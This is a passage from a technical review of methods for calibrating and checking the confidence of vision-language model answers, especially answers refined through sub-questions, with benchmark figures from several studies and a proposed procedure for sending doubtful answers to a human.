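The two-threshold rule doesn't specify which score to report with the answer it selects. If the software reports the refined answer's own score, the margin can make the inflation look worse. A refined answer replaces the base answer only if its score is at least 0.1 higher, so the rule favours answers whose scores rose most. Raising the margin to 0.3 would make switches rarer, but every reported refined score would be at least 0.3 above the base score.

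Recalibration addresses the score directly. It uses labelled answers to learn how often answers with a given score are right. Three methods are common:

- Temperature scaling divides the logits by one number before softmax. A number above 1 brings the probabilities closer together.
- Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve from score to accuracy.
- Isotonic regression fits a series of steps that can only stay level or rise as the score rises.

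*From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) reports that isotonic regression cut the calibration error of a token-based score by 90%, to 0.064, for Llama 3.1 8B on a set of hard math problems. But recalibration does not necessarily improve the choice of answer. *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026), which tested yes-or-no questions, notes that temperature scaling leaves every answer the same and reports almost no change in AUROC.

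Recalibrating base and refined scores separately could improve both the reported confidence and the choice between the two answers. Suppose that, in labelled data, base answers scoring around 0.55 are right 60% of the time and refined answers scoring around 0.68 are right 52% of the time. The two-threshold rule would switch to the refined answer, but a rule that compares these accuracies would keep the base answer and report a confidence of 0.60. Each refined answer in the labelled data should be the highest-scoring of four candidates, as in actual use, so that recalibration also corrects for the bias from picking the highest score.

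No published study appears to have tested this for sub-questions. The closest is *TASR* (2026), which uses isotonic regression to decide when a model has retrieved enough documents to answer. This successfully recalibrated a token-based margin but failed for the model's stated confidence, because 96.5% of the values were 5. Isotonic regression mapped all of those to the same probability, about 0.57, so a threshold could not separate them.

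Even recalibrating each question type separately leaves some confident mistakes. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) took this approach. In the type with the most answer options, 184 answers had scores of at least 0.99 before recalibration, but only 82.1% were right. Recalibration lowered their average score to 0.83, which is close to the group's accuracy but doesn't identify which 33 answers are wrong.

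### New models and new data

Both tuning and recalibration need questions with known answers, and the results may not carry over to a new model. *When to Assist and What to Suggest* (2026) compares six models that decide when to offer help. Keeping false alarms at 2% required a threshold of 0.725 for one model and 0.205 for another. In the worst case, using another model's threshold lowered F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms on a scale from 0 to 100, by 28 points.

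A threshold set on one group of questions can fail on another. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), a threshold set on MMLU-Pro was so strict for Qwen and Gemma that it accepted no answers on another multiple-choice test. *BALAR* (2026) tested a system that asks questions before it answers. With every model tested, the system was overconfident on one set of problems and underconfident on another, so lowering its confidence scores would help on the first set but hurt on the second.

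Some confidence thresholds transfer when the input changes. In *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026), a model answered questions about videos from either 18 frames or 6. With the same threshold, the error rate was 9.4% with 18 frames and 9.3% with 6, although the share of questions answered fell from 64% to 54%. The model and the questions were the same in both cases, so this result doesn't show that a threshold would transfer to a different model or different questions.

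Recalibrating on a modest amount of new labelled data can help. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026) found that thresholds set on English questions did not transfer to other languages. Recalibrating with 500 examples lowered the average per-language calibration error from 4.1% to 2.9%. However, confidence scores also ranked answers less well outside English, which temperature scaling does little to fix.

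Another option is to keep updating the correction as the user learns which answers were right. *MARGIN* (2026) does this for stated confidence, with a separate correction for each model and each of three confidence bands:

corrected confidence = stated confidence × (recent accuracy in the band / recent mean confidence in the band)

If a model's recent answers in the top confidence band averaged 0.90 confidence but only 60% were right, the correction lowers a stated confidence of 0.90 to 0.60. The same approach could work for refined answers, with separate corrections for base and refined scores. But the top band runs from 0.67 to 1, and every answer in it gets the same correction. If the sub-questions raise confidence in a wrong answer to 0.90, the correction lowers it to 0.60, as it does for every right answer at 0.90.

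## Which checks avoid relying on the inflated score?

Adjusting a confidence score cannot separate a wrong answer from right ones with the same score, so a user needs other information. The user can test the sub-answers or get a second answer to the question by a different route. Other options are to train the model to state more reliable confidence scores or to combine several scores into one.

### Letting the model pick its best sub-answers

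Jang and colleagues had the same model judge its own work. It wrote and answered five sub-questions, explained which were best, picked two, and gave one refined answer using only those two. In separate versions, it judged the sub-questions, the sub-answers, or both. The table gives accuracy in percent on three of the five benchmarks.

| Sub-answers in the prompt | Qwen: MMLU | MMMU | EgoSchema | LLaVA: MMLU | MMMU | EgoSchema |
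|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.1 | 50.2 | 68.0 | 66.2 | 45.1 | 43.0 |
| All five, unchecked | 67.7 | 47.6 | 69.0 | 63.4 | 46.1 | 39.8 |
| Two with the best sub-questions | 67.5 | 48.2 | 69.2 | 64.9 | 46.4 | 44.8 |
| Two with the best sub-answers | 67.3 | 49.4 | 67.0 | 65.1 | 47.2 | 45.2 |
| Two best overall | 67.2 | 49.9 | 68.0 | 64.6 | 47.0 | 45.8 |

On MMMU, all three checks recovered part of the accuracy that Qwen lost with unchecked sub-answers, but none restored the original 50.2%. Picking the two best sub-answers overall beat using all five unchecked on every benchmark for LLaVA, but on only two of the five benchmarks for Qwen. LLaVA's gain may come from having fewer sub-answers in the prompt rather than better ones. A run with two random sub-answers would test this.

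The prompts also limit what this check can catch. The model must pick two of the five, so it cannot reject them all, and in the mascot example only one was useful. When it judges sub-answers alone, the prompt leaves out the main question, so a true but irrelevant answer passes. This check would approve both sub-answers about the man at the curb because they were true. The procedure takes about nine model calls, compared with eleven for a full run of the original method. Jang and colleagues report only its accuracy, so its effect on confidence in wrong answers is unknown.

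### Checking one claim at a time

A model may judge a single claim better than a list. Liu, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Object Hallucinations with Verified Atomic Confidence Estimation*, do this for claims about images, with a method they call TACO:

1. A separate language model breaks the vision-language model's response into small claims and turns each into a yes-or-no question, such as "Is there a suitcase?"
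2. It rewords each question several ways.
3. The vision-language model answers every version while looking at the image, and the majority answer wins.
4. The language model corrects the original response to match, without seeing the image.

The confidence in a claim is either the share of answers that match the majority or a version weighted by token probability:

confidence = (1/n) × Σ pᵢ, summed over the answers that match the majority

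If four of five wordings get "yes", with probabilities 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.7, the share is 0.80 and the weighted version is 0.66.

Each question makes sense without the others, so the model doesn't have to read its earlier claims before answering. This removes one way that a mistake can make the next answer look certain. TACO also counteracts a tendency to answer yes. On HallusionBench, a set of questions designed to mislead models about images, LLaVA-1.5's share of "yes" answers was 12 percentage points too high before TACO and 0 to 2 points too high afterwards. For CogVLM2, another open model, TACO overcorrected, from 17 points too high to 7 or 8 points too low.

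In tests by Jang and colleagues, TACO reduced invented details in image descriptions. The share of descriptions with at least one such detail fell from 49.5% to about 29% for LLaVA-1.5 and from 34.8% to 28.4% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The descriptions also mentioned slightly fewer real objects, so a little of the gain may come from saying less. On simple questions about whether an object is present, every version of TACO lowered CogVLM2's score in the easiest setting, from 88.5% to between 86.1% and 87.4%.

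Liu and colleagues say that TACO improves calibration, but their main results measure accuracy and invented details, not calibration error. They do show that answers varied more between wordings when the majority answer was wrong, so disagreement is a useful warning. The rewording has to keep the question positive, though, because both models often gave inconsistent answers to questions like "Are there no balls in the image?", even when they answered the positive version correctly. Asking "Is he not waiting for a taxi?" would therefore be a poor test of the answer "taxi".

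With m claims and n wordings of each, TACO needs m + 2 calls to the language model and m × n to the vision-language model. For five claims with five wordings each, that is 32 calls, plus one for the original response.

Abbasli, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models*, give each claim in a text answer its own confidence:

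confidence in a claim = α × share of repeated responses that contain it + (1 − α) × verification score

The verification score comes from stated confidence or token probabilities, depending on the model. The researchers set α using labelled data, then recalibrate the claim scores. With about four claims per response, the method takes six calls, not counting the repeated responses.

For GPT-4o on TriviaQA, the best setting used agreement alone (α = 1) and had a calibration error of 0.006, compared with 0.096 for temperature scaling. But its AUROC was 0.62, compared with 0.77 for temperature scaling, so it was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. The method's calibration error was higher than that of simple token scores for Llama 3.1 8B (0.200 against 0.046) and Mistral 7B (0.123 against 0.044).

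Abbasli and colleagues report that the method fails on TruthfulQA, whose questions contain false premises or invite common misconceptions. With the method, GPT-4o's calibration error there was 0.412, compared with 0.118 with temperature scaling. They explain that the model generates false claims with high confidence and the method reproduces that confidence.

Their other figures suggest that the model was underconfident rather than overconfident. The error rate among accepted answers, averaged over every share of answers a user might accept, was 0.002. Because the confidence ranking was worse than chance, the average could be that low only if nearly every answer was marked correct. A calibration error of 0.412 would then mean that the model's average confidence in those answers was about 0.59. The other models' figures show the same pattern, so the marking may have been too lenient. This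 GPT-4o result also used α = 0, so it provides no evidence about agreement.

Any check like this may still fail when the question has a false premise. If the question is "What is the man waiting for?" but he has only stopped to tie his shoe, every claim about the terminal and the suitcase can be true while all four options are wrong. Claim checks also miss evidence that the text leaves out, such as the bus stop sign.

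### Repeating the whole procedure

Counting the answers from repeated runs can recover the uncertainty lost when a single run commits to one sub-answer, and it doesn't use the inflated score. In the blurred-sign example, each run draws one reading of the sign and then answers, so on average 61% of runs answer "taxi". This equals the model's confidence in "taxi" averaged over both readings, whereas a single run would report 0.95 after writing "a taxi rank".

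This works only if every run draws new sub-answers. Jang and colleagues' four candidates do not meet this condition, because they all use pairs from the same five sub-answers and the model always picks the most likely token. If one of the five sub-answers is wrong about the sign, every candidate whose pair includes it has the same error. Agreement among those candidates is therefore a poor measure of uncertainty about the sub-answers.

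The share is also imprecise when there are few runs. With ten runs and a true share of 0.61, the standard error is about 0.15. Choosing the most common answer also raises the measured share. If a model is evenly split between two answers, the more common answer's share averages 0.69 over five runs and 0.62 over ten. This is the same selection effect that raises the score of the best of four candidates, but here it shrinks as the number of runs grows.

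Running the model more times doesn't help if it keeps making the same mistake, as may have happened with pet breeds in the tests by Welch and colleagues. If the sign marks a bus stop but the model reads it as a taxi rank 98% of the time, about 93% of runs will answer "taxi", and a thousand runs would only give a more precise estimate of that figure.

The other drawback is the number of model calls. A run with two sub-questions takes four calls (one to write the sub-questions, two to answer them and one for the final answer), so ten runs take 40.

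### Using the split question to test the direct answer

Splitting a question can be used to check the direct answer rather than replace it. In *Decompose and Compare Consistency* (Yang, Yan and Agrawal, 2024), a vision-language model first answers the question directly. It then answers sub-questions about the image, and either the same model or a separate language model uses the results to answer the main question. If this answer matches the direct one, the method marks the direct answer as reliable.

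Checking whether the model's first and second answers agree gives a yes or no, so a high token probability cannot affect the result. The second answer comes from the sub-questions and sub-answers, whereas Jang and colleagues' prompt tells the model to refer to its previous answer. Agreement is weaker evidence in their setup, because a model that simply repeats its previous answer will also agree.

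A longer version of the method uses both the original vision-language model and the separate language model, which does not receive the image. If only one model's verdict agrees with the direct answer, the method adds a second round of sub-questions. If the verdicts still differ, the method uses the language model's verdict when neither has changed and the vision-language model's when both have.

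Yang and colleagues tested three models on six sets of image questions. They used the Brier score, which here is the share of answers the method misjudges, because both the verdict and the outcome are yes or no. The table shows that share as a percentage, averaged over the six sets. The first row is the models' error rate.

| Rule | LLaVA-1.5 7B | Idefics2 8B | InternVL1.5 26B |
|---|---|---|---|
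| Accept every answer | 50.1 | 40.2 | 32.1 |
| Threshold on token probabilities | 37.4 | 35.6 | 27.6 |
| Agreement between rewordings of the question | 34.3 | 36.4 | 32.0 |
| Split question, same model concludes | 36.7 | 30.8 | 26.8 |
| Split question, language model concludes | 32.4 | 34.8 | 33.8 |
| Both, with a second round if needed | 31.4 | 30.5 | 29.1 |

For InternVL, the strongest of the three models, checking whether reworded questions got the same answer worked no better than accepting every answer, while splitting the question reduced the share of misjudged answers by about five percentage points. This suggests that reaching an answer a different way can reveal mistakes that repeating the question misses. But the advantage of splitting over a token threshold came entirely from MathVista, where 23.8% of answers were misjudged with splitting and 36.5% with the threshold. On the other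 five datasets, the average was 27.4% with splitting and 25.8% with the threshold.

The best version also depended on the model. The weakest model gained most from a separate language model, while the strongest did better without one. Yang and colleagues suggest that weak models reason poorly over their own sub-answers. A user would need some labelled questions to choose between versions.

The results don't show how many wrong answers the method accepted. The other measure reported, effective reliability, is the share of accepted right answers minus the share of accepted wrong ones. For yes-or-no verdicts, this equals accuracy minus the misjudged share, so it adds no information beyond accuracy. A method that rejects many right answers can get the same figure as one that accepts many wrong ones, although the second is much worse for someone worried about confident mistakes.

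The method generates four to six sub-questions per question, so one round takes about eight calls. It would fail on the original curb example because the terminal and the suitcase also point to a taxi, so the second answer would match the first. On the mascot question, it could make the opposite mistake and flag a correct "yes", since most answers that used sub-questions there were wrong.

### Gathering evidence for a doubtful answer

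Instead of comparing two answers, ReCoVERR looks for facts in the image that support the first one. Srinivasan, Hessel and colleagues (2024), in *Selective "Selective Prediction"*, designed it for systems that decline to answer when confidence is too low. A user sets a maximum error rate, such as 20%, and the software accepts answers above a matching threshold. For the rest, ReCoVERR does the following:

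1. It turns the answer into a statement, such as "The man is waiting for a taxi."
2. It collects basic facts from an object detector and an image captioner.
3. A language model writes ten sub-questions and the vision-language model answers them.
4. The software keeps a sub-answer only if its confidence is at least 80% (100% minus the maximum error rate) and if reversing it would change the probability of the statement by at least 0.2, according to a language model.
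5. If the facts it has kept give the statement a probability of at least 0.9, it accepts the original answer. Otherwise it asks ten more questions, for up to ten rounds, and then declines.

In one of the paper's examples, a model answers with 0.53 confidence that the colours on a bus match the UK flag. When asked about the bus itself, it answers "yellow and blue" with 0.93 confidence. The UK flag has no yellow, so the software returns no answer.

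The table shows results on A-OKVQA with a maximum error rate of 20%. The last column is a calculation from the published averages.

| Model | Questions answered, % | Errors among answers, % | Errors among newly accepted answers, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2, not recalibrated | 24.1 → 47.3 | 14.9 → 21.7 | 29 |
| BLIP-2, recalibrated | 21.9 → 36.7 | 11.9 → 16.1 | 22 |
| InstructBLIP, recalibrated | 56.6 → 65.0 | 17.5 → 18.6 | 26 |
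| LLaVA-1.5 | 59.3 → 72.7 | 16.5 → 19.5 | 33 |

Three of the four systems kept their overall error rate below the 20% limit, but only because the answers they had already accepted were wrong less often than the limit allowed. The newly accepted answers were wrong 22% to 33% of the time, although Srinivasan and colleagues intended each to be at least 80% likely to be right. When the limit was 10%, all four systems exceeded it.

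This may be because the software treats a sub-answer as a fact once it passes the 80% test. In another of the paper's examples, three sub-answers with confidences of 0.95, 0.80 and 0.86 support the claim that a vegetarian would eat a certain meal. If their errors were independent, all three would be right only 65% of the time. The software also checks the evidence after each round and stops as soon as there is enough, so a wrong answer has up to ten chances to pass.

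In one experiment, lowering the minimum confidence for sub-answers from 0.8 to 0.5 raised BLIP-2's error rate from 16.1% to 28.4% and InstructBLIP's from 18.6% to 25.9%. The main questions and the models stayed the same, so the less certain sub-answers led the systems to accept more wrong answers. Removing the relevance test left both error rates unchanged, so for these systems, whether a sub-answer was likely to be true mattered much more than whether it was relevant.

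ReCoVERR therefore avoids the refined answer's score but depends on the scores of the sub-answers. These should be less prone to inflation because they come from direct questions about the image, but they still need calibration. With BLIP-2 calibrated on A-OKVQA and used on OK-VQA, the error rate reached 25.7%, above the 20% limit. The method also takes a lot of computation, since ten rounds require 100 sub-answers. For recalibrated BLIP-2, most of the extra answers came from the detector and captioner alone, which raised the share of questions answered from 21.9% to 33.6% before the model answered any sub-questions.

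### Training the model to rate what it sees

Xiao, Xu and Gan (2026), in *VL-Calibration*, train a model to state one confidence for its description of an image and another for its reasoning. A single number can't show whether the model doubts what the sign says or what the sign implies. They combine the two with a harmonic mean:

combined confidence = 2 × seeing × reasoning / (seeing + reasoning)

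If the model gives 0.40 for the sign and 0.95 for the reasoning, the combined score is 0.56, compared with 0.68 for an ordinary average. That is still too high if the answer depends on reading the sign correctly, because the model's confidence in that reading is only 0.40. But training rewards the model when the combined score matches its accuracy, so it can learn to adjust the two scores to compensate.

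The reward has three parts. The first rewards correct answers, the second rewards combined confidence that matches correctness, and the third rewards confidence in seeing that matches an estimate of how well the model saw the image. Nobody had labelled the descriptions as right or wrong, so Xiao and colleagues made this estimate by hiding 80% of the image and measuring how much the probabilities of the description's words changed. If they change a lot, the description must depend on the image. The estimate is highest when the change is large and the model was also certain of its words.

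On average over 13 benchmarks, training reduced the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL's calibration error from 0.421 to 0.098 and raised its AUROC from 0.52 to 0.76. The best earlier training method reached 0.167 and 0.69. Asking for two confidence scores made little difference by itself, lowering a standard training method's calibration error only from 0.167 to 0.164. Rewarding accurate confidence in seeing lowered the error to 0.121, and stronger penalties for uncertain descriptions that led to wrong answers lowered it further to 0.098.

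The researchers also removed the images from a set of math problems and measured average stated confidence:

| Model | With image | Without image |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.93 | 0.70 |
| Standard calibration training | 0.94 | 0.53 |
| Separate scores for seeing and reasoning | 0.83 | 0.22 |

The original model was 70% confident about diagrams it could not see. Such a model could answer sub-questions about a missing image and then treat its own guesses as evidence. Training reduced this problem considerably, but a misread sign is harder to notice than a missing image. If the model confidently reads a bus stop sign as a taxi sign, the estimate is high even though the reading is wrong, because the description depends on the image and its words have low uncertainty. Another model judged 1,500 descriptions, and a description it judged correct had a higher estimate than one it judged incorrect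 about 75% of the time.

This approach requires access to the model's weights, and Xiao and colleagues did not test it with sub-questions. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* found that the approach can also make stated confidence depend less on the reasoning in a particular answer.

### Merging two confidence signals

Users who cannot retrain a model can still combine the scores it provides. Dang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Instinct vs. Reflection*, merge token probability and stated confidence for multiple-choice questions about images. They compute five features for each answer: its token probability, its stated confidence, how close those two are, the gap between the two most likely options, and how concentrated the probabilities are. A formula fitted to labelled answers turns these into one score:

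merged confidence = σ(b + w₁x₁ + … + w₅x₅), with no weight below zero

Here σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1 and the x values are the features. No weight can be negative, so increasing a feature never lowers the score. A final shift makes average confidence equal to accuracy without changing the order of the answers.

The merged score had a lower calibration error than either original score in most combinations of model and benchmark, but it did not improve ranking as consistently. For InternVL3.5-8B on MMMU-Pro, merging reduced calibration error from 0.42 for stated confidence to 0.02, but it also reduced AUROC from 0.70 to 0.60. Token probability ranked answers no better than chance there, and adding it apparently made the useful ranking from stated confidence worse. The final shift preserves the order of the merged scores, but that order can already be worse than the one given by stated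 confidence alone.

The method needs little extra computation, but it requires token probabilities and labelled answers. Dang and colleagues did not test it on refined answers. A formula fitted to direct answers could fail there, because the same sub-answers might raise both the token probability and the stated confidence. For example, if "taxi" has a token probability of 0.80 and the model states 85% confidence, the two numbers may be close only because both reflect the same mention of a suitcase.

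### A procedure for accepting or rejecting a refined answer

These results suggest a way to decide whether to accept a refined answer without using its confidence score. The procedure is inferred from the evidence, and the combination has not been tested.

1. Get a direct answer and keep it out of all later prompts.
2. Have the model write three sub-questions, at least one of which looks for evidence of a different answer. Have it answer each one separately, with the image but without the main question, and then answer the main question using the results.
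3. Repeat step 2 ten times with random drawing switched on, using new sub-questions and sub-answers each time.
4. Record the most common answer, the share of runs that gave it, and whether it matches the direct answer.
5. Run the same steps on questions with known answers and find out how often answers with a similar record were right. Accept the new answer only if that rate is high enough.

Suppose a user needs accepted answers to be right at least 90% of the time, and the sign above the man at the curb is blurred. The direct answer is "taxi", which is also the answer in six of the ten runs. The other four give "bus". Among labelled questions where the direct answer matched the answer from five to seven runs, only 62% of answers were right. The user should therefore send this question to a human, even though a single refined answer might have scored 0.95. If the sub-answers describe a taxi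 rank sign in the "taxi" runs and a bus stop sign in the "bus" runs, the reviewer only has to check the sign.

Each run takes five calls, so the whole procedure takes 51. A user who can't make that many calls could do a single run first and send the question to a human if that run's answer differs from the direct one. The labelled set also has to be reasonably large. If 46 of 50 similar answers were right, the observed rate is 92%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 81% to 97%.

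The known answers in step 5 correct for the upward bias in agreement, but they cannot identify a mistake the model makes every time. If the model reads the sign as a taxi rank in all ten runs, its answer will look like the most reliable ones in the labelled set. Catching this kind of mistake requires evidence from outside the model, such as a separate text reader or a person checking a random sample of the accepted answers.
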